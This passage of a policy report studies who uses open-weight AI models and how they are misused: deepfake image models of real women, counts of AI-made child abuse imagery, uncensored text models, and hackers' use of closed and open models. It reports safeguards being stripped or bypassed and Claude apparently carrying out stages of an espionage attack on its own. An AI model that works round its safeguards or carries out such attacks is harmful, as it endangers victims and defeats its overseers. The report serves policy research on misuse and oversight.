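| Russia | 7.6% | 43% | about 3% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 49% | about 3% |

The estimates of AI use start with visits to AI websites from Windows computers whose owners share usage data with Microsoft. Misra and colleagues excluded people who used their computer for less than 90 minutes a month, then calculated:

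share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The phone adjustment is based on each country's general web traffic, so it assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their other browsing. That assumption could be badly wrong for DeepSeek. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek's popularity in many places was linked to its being a default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, and a count that starts from Windows computers could miss many of those users.

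The figures for China and Russia are particularly uncertain. Misra and colleagues warn that their data is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Their list of AI services includes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but omits two other Chinese chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi. If Microsoft used the same list for its DeepSeek figures, the 89% figure is too high.

Nearly all of this is hosted use. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's growth to its free chatbot, which requires no credit card, to promotion by Chinese companies, and to its open licence. Someone who opens the chatbot on a phone benefits from the free access and the promotion, but benefits from the licence only indirectly, for example if a local company uses the open model to build a better service.

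Free chatbots have not closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures, puts AI use among working-age people in the second quarter of 2026 at 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6, but it hardly changed in relative terms, since use grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

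Developers are more likely than chatbot users to benefit from the weights themselves. In SlashData's survey, 89% of developers in both Greater China and East Asia used open models, compared with 79% worldwide. But many of them may pay for hosted access instead of running the models themselves, and East Asia includes some rich countries, so the survey is weak evidence of how developers in poorer countries use the weights.

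### Adapting models to neglected languages

Having a copy of a model's parameters makes the clearest difference for languages that large developers neglect. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda, was built from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Its developer has since used Google's Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train but need less computing power to run, and they can run on a phone. Developers can also train them on speech, which helps people who cannot read well.

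The developer needed the parameters, not just a low price, to train the model and put it on phones, and could change suppliers without anyone's permission. Munga argues that African developers use Chinese models because they are affordable and useful, not out of a preference for China. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) reports that some Africans use local models instead, including South Africa's InkubaLM.

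Closed models can also improve quickly in languages with many paying customers, without users needing the weights. On a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft thinks this improvement helped increase AI use in South Korea, along with government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoons. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes similar progress in Japanese.

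Korean and Japanese have wealthy speakers and plenty of training text. Companies have less reason to invest in Uganda's smaller languages, so local developers may have to adapt models to them. Sunflower shows that they can, but it is one project, and most published derivatives still list English or a few other languages.

### What stops people in poorer countries

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. The largest differences are in internet access and skills.

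| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |

People who do get online seem keen to use AI. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population used it in early 2025, but 34% of those with internet access did. In the 15 countries in the study with the lowest internet access, an average of 23% of connected people used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. Misra and colleagues conclude that access is a bigger barrier than lack of interest. They may overstate this, because people with internet access in a poor country are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours, and the method sets a minimum value for computer ownership that could inflate AI use in the poorest countries.

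A local model can help someone with an unreliable connection because it works offline after the download. But the download can be a problem. At 10 megabits per second, a 4 GB model takes almost an hour, and the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take two weeks. A hosted chatbot needs very little data per message but needs a connection every time.

Hardware is a greater obstacle. A high-end gaming card such as the RTX 5090 costs roughly as much as Kenya's annual GDP per person, about $1,950. It also needs a powerful computer and steady electricity. Developers can rent a card abroad instead, but they then need a good internet connection and a way to pay. For most people, a small model on a phone they already own is much more realistic, if someone has trained it in a language they speak.

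## What the user base implies for misuse

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is making fake images of real people, mostly women, which takes only a small model and a consumer computer. Hackers seem to prefer closed models, but much of the evidence for this comes from the companies that run those models, which cannot see how people use other models. For both kinds of misuse, it matters how much of the harm would have happened without open weights.

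### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added harm "marginal risk" and defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. If a fraudster uses an open-weight model to write an email that ChatGPT would have written just as readily, the open model has added no risk.

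Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An analyst studying phishing, for example, would:

1. specify who might misuse a model and how
2. find out how much phishing criminals already do without open models
3. check how well spam filters and other defences work
4. look for evidence that open models make phishing worse
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against the increase
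6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking, disinformation, scams and intimate images. Most of the studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, but this did not show that the models were safe. The models of early 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

The main reply is that a release is permanent but the conditions that affect its risk change. Kapoor and colleagues accept that developers cannot withdraw open models and can barely monitor them, and they expect the risk to change as models and defences improve.

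The risk an open-weight model adds beyond that of closed models can change even if the open model stays the same. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that safeguards on closed tools did little to stop the hackers that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, studied. Where that is true, an open model without safeguards adds less risk. But closed developers can improve their safeguards. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as requests for help developing ransomware. An open-weight model that added little risk at release could therefore add more a year later. It could also add less, if defenders have since fixed the weaknesses it helps people exploit.

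Earlier releases also become part of the existing technology. A developer may be right that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but ten such releases can add up to a large increase in danger.

### Image models that depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied modified image generators that anyone could download. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a site for sharing such models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, four in five of them adapters, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

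Like other download counts, this one does not show how many people were involved, and each model can produce any number of pictures. The tag does not prove a sexual purpose either. Uploaders had also tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and fewer than 0.5% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

The researchers examined 15,349 of the more popular versions of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each model's name and description but generated no images. About 2,080 of the models were made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197. Use of Flux for this purpose grew quickly after its release in August 2024. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai depicted a real person.

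Some targets were not famous. More than a thousand of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The marginal risk is probably substantial here. People could already fake intimate images with photo-editing software, but doing it well took skill and time. Hawkins and colleagues note that closed image generators often have filters that make such pictures harder to produce, while someone running an open model at home can leave the filters out. Closed services can also fail to prevent these images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind them, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

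### AI-made child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

The total rose modestly, but its makeup shifted toward video. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that videos rose from 13 to 3,440. Subtracting the videos from the totals implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The AI videos were also more severe, with 65% in UK law's most serious category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

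The number of reports containing this material grew faster, from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Those 491 reports were still only about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports of abuse imagery that the charity confirmed in 2025.

All these figures depend on what analysts find and recognise. Analysts label an image as AI-made if, for instance, it contains obvious mistakes, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As image generators improve, analysts could mistake more AI-made images for photographs. The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of offenders, because some creators make large sets depicting the same child, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes.

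The totals do not separate images made with open-weight models from those made with closed ones. The charity has found AI-made material on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media, so at least some of it reaches people through commercial services.

### Text models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts text models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 original models of this kind, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Together they made up about 0.5% of the 2.56 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026.

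People published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when new software automated most of the work. After that, they published about 338 a month.

Other counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,104 candidates and identified about 11,000 as uncensored. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs summarises, covered 8,608 and found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The researchers used different search and classification methods. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its candidates and did not measure its error rate, so the 10a Labs totals are approximate.

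10a Labs counted models, not downloads, so its census measures supply. For image models, there is some evidence of demand. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues examined, models with sexual titles had about 700,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the sample's total. Many of those models may generate only images of imaginary adults.

Using a text model without safeguards is not necessarily misuse. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and many people want uncensored fiction or roleplay, which was a major use of open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

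Most of these programs probably have few users, since they averaged seven GitHub stars each, or about 11,600 in total. Their descriptions show what their makers intended, but not whether anyone used them to commit a crime.

### A few uploaders supply many users

A small number of people supply much of this material. The 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had uploaded one model each, and one account had uploaded 975. Tips were probably not the main motive, since the models had earned about $1,500 in total.

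For text models, the concentration is greatest among repackagers. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, which are the versions most home users can run. One of the three seems to have had no special interest in uncensored models, which made up only 6% of the models it converted.

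The typical uploader therefore published a single model and may have done little harm. A much smaller group uploads most of the models, and surveys that weight every account equally would miss its importance.

### Do hackers use open or closed models?

Hackers use both open-weight and closed models, and the published evidence points mostly to closed ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that state-backed groups and criminals continue to use commercially available models. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the people behind these accounts had used Claude to develop malware.

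Anthropic can detect misuse of its own models only. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's figures therefore cannot show how many hackers use open-weight models.

Cisco's evidence does not depend on monitoring by the model developers. Its researchers found records of prompts that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and the hackers had used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But the records came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which normally use models in the cloud, so someone who used only a local model would be much less likely to appear. The sample also over-represents careless hackers, since careful ones would not have exposed their records.

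| Source | Evidence | Misuse it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Accounts that Anthropic banned | All use of other developers' models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Investigations of attacks, use of Gemini, and Google's own research | Private use that leaves no recognisable trace |
| Biasini | Prompt records from hackers' machines | Local models and careful hackers |
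| 10a Labs | Public models and programs | Private programs and closed models |

The bias could be large. Suppose that equal numbers of criminals use open and closed models, and that investigators detect one in ten of those who use closed models but only one in a hundred of those who use open models. Their records would contain ten closed-model users for every open-model user.

A case in Google's report shows how hard it can be to identify the model used in an attack. A criminal group had a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in an administration tool. Google was highly confident that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because of the style of the code. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but it did not name another.

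Hackers' efforts to get premium accounts are a better reason to think that many prefer closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found them going to considerable trouble to get anonymous access to these accounts, and Cisco found some using stolen ones. They would have less reason to do this if a free model on their own computer worked equally well. Even services that claim to have their own models may rely on closed ones. Xanthorox, which sells AI to criminals, made this claim but used commercial models, according to a February 2026 report by Google. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* names Gemini among them.

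Some misuse cases involve open-weight models. Malware used by APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, sent requests to open models hosted on Hugging Face and received commands for collecting a victim's files (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The group relied on Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access. In Cisco's records, one hacker gave up on a model with safeguards and finished the task with an uncensored one.

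Hackers' preference for closed models may weaken as open ones improve. In mid-2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that open-weight models were already speeding up expert attackers' work but could not run complete campaigns on their own. That assessment came before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

### People at home and customers of services

People often picture a misuser as someone alone at home with a modified model. The deepfake evidence best supports this picture, since people downloaded the models millions of times and consumer hardware can run them. The evidence for text models is thinner. The scan of exposed Ollama servers found 201 with standard instructions to ignore safety rules, but it could not detect most home users.

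Other misusers never download a model and instead use a service that someone else has set up. The GitHub programs that 10a Labs found included 110 that mentioned the messaging app Telegram. Some of these let people with no technical skill chat with an uncensored model through a Telegram bot.

Legal businesses supply some of the same models. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French company Mistral. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used this model or Venice's API, including chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

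Nobody seems to have counted how many misusers belong to each group. The groups are connected, because one skilled person can modify a model at home and offer it as a service to thousands of customers. The operator could report those customers, but an operator who profits from crime would not want to.

What people achieve still depends heavily on their skill. Biasini reports that novices could produce malicious tools that more or less worked but struggled to improve or use them, while experts built sophisticated ones. But a less skilled hacker can still do damage by trying many targets. One French-speaking hacker, whom Cisco judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to scan 9,180 machines and collected passwords and code from 54.

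Anthropic is more worried about unskilled attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who attacked several victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases show what a few people can do rather than what most novices achieve. Cisco's records probably give a better picture of ordinary hacking.

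### When one user is enough

Averages are most misleading when a single person can do enormous harm. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account holder a risk score from 0 to 100, and the average was 46.8. The only account holder they describe as scoring 100 ran an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. That attacker used 30 of the techniques on a standard list, fewer than several low-risk attackers, but unlike them had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

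In another case, criminals broke into one software company and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers, according to Anthropic. AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers in both cases used Claude, a closed model, so neither is evidence of harm from open weights. But they show how much more harm some users can cause than others.

Biological weapons are the most serious example. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern. The broadcaster WDBO reported that Anthropic found someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Anthropic could detect the request only because it runs the model.

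Surveys of users are almost useless for finding people able and willing to carry out a major attack. If there were one such person among 10 million home users, a random survey of 10,000 would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including them, and they would be unlikely to answer honestly. Estimates of this risk have to come from tests of what models can do and from evidence about dangerous groups, not from the habits of ordinary users.

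### How model size limits harm

The hardware needed for misuse depends on the harm. Making deepfakes takes very little, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that people can even create new deepfake models on a consumer computer. Limiting access to powerful chips would therefore do almost nothing to prevent deepfake abuse.

Small models may be enough for simple fraud. About 41% of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they fit on many laptops when compressed. A model of that size can write a plausible phishing email or keep up a conversation with a victim, though a larger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

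The most capable open-weight models are the most likely to help with complex hacking or dangerous biology, and they are far too large to run on most home computers. To use a model like Kimi K3, most people would have to rent hardware or use a hosting service, so another company would usually know who was paying.

This barrier is much weaker against governments and wealthy criminal groups, which can buy or rent what they need. It is also weaker against people who steal access. Axios reported that some hackers in Cisco's study appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies rather than paying for their own computing.

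Compression alone will not let people run the largest models on ordinary home computers. Kimi K3 would need 700 GB even at 2 bits per parameter. A 24 GB graphics card can hold about 39 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with 4.5 GB set aside for working memory. To fit on that card, a model as capable as K3 would need to have about 70 times fewer parameters than K3.

Better small models do more to weaken the hardware barrier, because they give home users abilities that once required a much larger model. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds, the need for expensive hardware delays home access to a dangerous ability by only 6 to 12 months, perhaps somewhat longer.

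That delay is useful if defenders can repair the weaknesses that a new model exposes. It helps less with biological weapons, because vaccines and other protections can take much longer to develop and distribute. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills, which may remain harder to acquire than the computer.

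## Where oversight can reach

A government that wanted to supervise open-weight models could place duties on the developer, the Hugging Face Hub, repackagers, hosts and routers, cloud companies, businesses that deploy the models, or individuals who run them. Each sees only part of how the models are used, and only the developer can prevent a release.

### Developers

Developers see what people do in their own apps and APIs, but not what happens to copies on other people's machines. Those apps and APIs can account for a large share of use. At least 29% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in June 2026 went to developers serving their own open-weight models.

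A rule for developers would need to cover only a few of them to reach most downloads. Hugging Face found that 80.22% of downloads from its Hub came from the 50 most downloaded accounts, though some of those accounts probably belong to repackagers or hobbyists.

Before a release, developers can test a model, make it safer or decide to keep it closed. According to SmarterX, the startup Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages, from a monitored API to published parameters, and widening access only when the evidence supports it. During the monitored stage, the developer can watch for misuse and still withdraw the model. The developer learns less about what attackers could do with the parameters, unless it also lets testers fine-tune the model.

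The main gap is in oversight of foreign developers. An American or European regulator can penalise a Chinese company that sells access to its models in the regulator's territory, but it can't easily stop that company from publishing files in China.

### The Hugging Face Hub

The Hub handles billions of downloads a month but does not see what people do with the files. Because downloads are so concentrated, it could review the models that account for nearly all of them. In August 2026, 1.5% of its 2.96 million models had 99.2% of downloads:

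2,960,000 × 0.015 = 44,400 models

At two hours each, the reviews would take about 89,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would spend much of their time on harmless embedding models. The remaining 0.8% of downloads would still be more than 20 million a month at July's rate.

New models are another problem. baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) reports that the total had grown from 2.43 million, apparently since the start of the year, a rate of more than 2,000 models a day. Nobody knows in advance which models will become popular, so a review triggered by downloads would come after many people had the files.

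If reviewers removed a model from the Hub, existing copies would still work, and people could get it from other sites, such as ModelScope, or upload it to the Hub again under a new name. The Hub could recognise an identical file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. But quantizing the model or training it briefly changes the hash, so to recognise a modified copy, the Hub would have to compare the parameters themselves, as the tool in *modelDNA* does.

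Hugging Face lets uploaders put a model behind a gate, so that people who want the files must log in, share their username and email address, and sometimes wait for the uploader's approval. The company has also blocked access to models itself. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a text model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a forum notorious for racist abuse. A gate restricts access only to the copy behind it, and users got around Meta's gate for Llama 3 8B by sharing copies elsewhere on Hugging Face.

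### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, the image-model site that hosted most of the known deepfake models, removed a whole category of content, mainly because of pressure from payment companies. In spring 2025 it stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These steps did not satisfy its card processor, which stopped handling its payments on 23 May (LA Weekly).

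On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including inoffensive ones. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new rules in the United States and Europe.

Much of the material moved to other sites. Many users took their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, but payment processors pressured it too, and in July it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Others organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before Civitai deleted them. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models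 of Real People*.

Those 5,000 are about one in seven of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that researchers had found on Civitai at the end of 2024, though the two counts use different definitions. Others may be on private disks or less prominent sites. The ban therefore probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but no one seems to have measured whether people made fewer fake images.

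Payment companies had power over Civitai because it sold a virtual currency that users spent on generating images. They would have much less power over volunteers who share files for free. The companies' pressure also led Civitai to remove lawful material, and the public had no say in the decision.

### Repackagers, hosts and cloud companies

Repackagers can refuse to convert a model and can clearly record where a copy came from. Three of them received over 22% of downloads of recent models, but they do not see how people use the files. Three accounts also made about half of the compressed copies of uncensored text models. Persuading those three to stop would make such models less convenient to run, at least until others replaced them.

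Hosts see much more, because they very probably handle most use of open-weight models, measured in tokens, including most use of the largest models. They can filter requests, keep records, close accounts, and change their rules as soon as they discover a new kind of abuse. A router can do the same for requests that pass through it.

Rules for hosts would have to cover small companies as well as large ones. OpenRouter alone had 131 inference providers by late 2026, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that doesn't check its customers. Some legal businesses openly sell uncensored models, and others operate in countries that may not cooperate. Hosts also can't monitor models that people run on their own machines.

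Cloud companies normally can't read the prompts on servers they rent out, so a customer running Kimi K3 to attack a hospital could look much like one running it to answer customers' emails. Identity checks would mostly help investigators trace an attack afterwards, and they would be less useful if the attacker had used a stolen account. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish parameters, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one possible chokepoint, but only for the largest models.

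### Businesses and individuals

Businesses that deploy open-weight models are easier to regulate than anonymous users, because they have addresses, customers and money to lose. They can test a model on the task they will use it for, keep records and have a person check important decisions. No reliable estimate exists of their share of open-weight use, and many businesses don't know which model is inside the software they buy.

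The policy writer Dean Ball expects the Trump administration to use this route against Chinese models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* quotes him predicting that the administration will "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around their use. That risk might lead companies to abandon Chinese models without a formal ban, which is what the proposed disclosure rule is meant to encourage, but criminals would have no reason to comply.

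The 5 to 30 million people who probably run models at home are the hardest group to supervise. The law can still punish what they do. For example, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. But police usually need a victim, a website or an informant to lead them to the offender. Searching home computers for models would be extremely intrusive, and most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

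### European law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists up-to-date documentation and a copyright policy among these duties. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

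Providers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, they must publish the parameters and information about the model's structure and use, under a licence that lets others freely use, change and share the model. The EU's test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, but Kimi K3 probably still fails it because its licence sets special terms for large hosting businesses.

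The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and K3 is probably one of those too. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would take 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot reported training the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

People who modify a model rarely become providers. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), modifiers become providers only if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

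The threshold, one third of the original training computation, is high. Suppose a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as the original training, so a modifier would need about 10 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A hobbyist who trains the model three times on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 15 million tokens, about 1/670,000 of that amount.

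The threshold is lower for smaller models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²². A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about 23,000 hours to do that many, which costs roughly $46,000 to $69,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. A startup could afford this, but few hobbyists would spend that much.

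Very few modifiers therefore qualify. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and 126 more that might be. Even if all 327 were modifications of earlier models, they would equal 0.05% of the roughly 650,000 derivatives on the Hub in February 2026. Some modifications of small models could qualify without appearing on Epoch's list, but the total is probably in the tens or low hundreds.

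The rule spares hobbyists much paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes only a small amount of training, and a repackager can supply millions of people without doing any. Ball's draft for an American federal law instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as its developer. Without further exemptions, that could cover hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom pose no unusual risk.

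The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026, while developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There seems to be no public case so far of the Commission fining an open-weight developer or treating a modifier as a provider.

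### United States policy

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

The administration has been stricter with closed models. In 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider release, according to the Center for American Progress. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that new guidelines ask developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing before release. Testing is voluntary, and American open-weight models are exempt (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the guidelines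 (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026), and in October it was still unclear which models they covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a danger but can't recall an open one. The exemption may make little difference for now, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months and few would count as state of the art.

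Competition with China probably explains much of the government's caution. A group of senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

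Other bills could restrict open releases. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of the most powerful models before developers deploy them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), and it explicitly counts an open-source release as deployment. In September 2026 the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

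The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Developers can't do this to copies on other people's computers, so unless the bill makes an exception, it would in effect forbid them from publishing the parameters of any model it covers.

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), giving others a model to modify or copy would count as deployment. The text lists releasing parameters as an example of a "substantial modification" that could require a new risk assessment. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Such an order could stop a planned release.

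That version, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the estimate above, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach this threshold, ten times as many as Moonshot reported for K2. The bill could therefore miss the most capable open-weight models while covering larger closed ones. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

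*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability extended to copies that strangers had modified, it could deter open releases even without a ban. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months, and any parameters published in the meantime would stay public.

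A House disclosure bill, H.R. 8094, is more favourable to openness. AlgeriaTech's *The Bill That Tests Washington’s AI Patience* reports that it would exempt fully open-source models because their developers already disclose so much. Many open-weight developers withhold their training data, so it is unclear how many of their models would qualify.

### Regulating use or release

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked Congress in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American releases.

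Regulating hosts and deployers would preserve many of these benefits. Researchers could still study the parameters, and developers could still adapt models to neglected languages. Hosts could focus on customers who behave suspiciously, and governments could adjust the rules as they learned more. The rules would also apply to Chinese models that people run in Europe or America, even though European and American governments have little control over what Chinese developers publish.

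American law may be another reason to avoid restricting releases. The US Constitution protects speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether parameters count as speech. He argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

The case for controlling release is strongest when one user could cause a catastrophe. A host that blocks 99% of dangerous requests gives little protection against someone who can run the same model privately, and better small models will gradually make private use easier. The decision to release is the last chance for a few identifiable people to prevent all dangerous use of the model. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it would be reckless to rely on every later host to stop them.

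This argument is much weaker for most other models. People can already make deepfakes with image generators that are permanently available, so restrictions on new language models would not help the victims. Much fraud also needs only a small model. Stopping these harms depends more on websites, payment companies, hosts and the police, even though each misses many offenders.

A national rule on release also applies only to developers it can reach. If the United States stopped Meta from publishing a dangerous model, and a Chinese company published a similar one a few months later, the rule would have delayed public access to such a model by only those months. Longer protection would require China to restrict such releases too.
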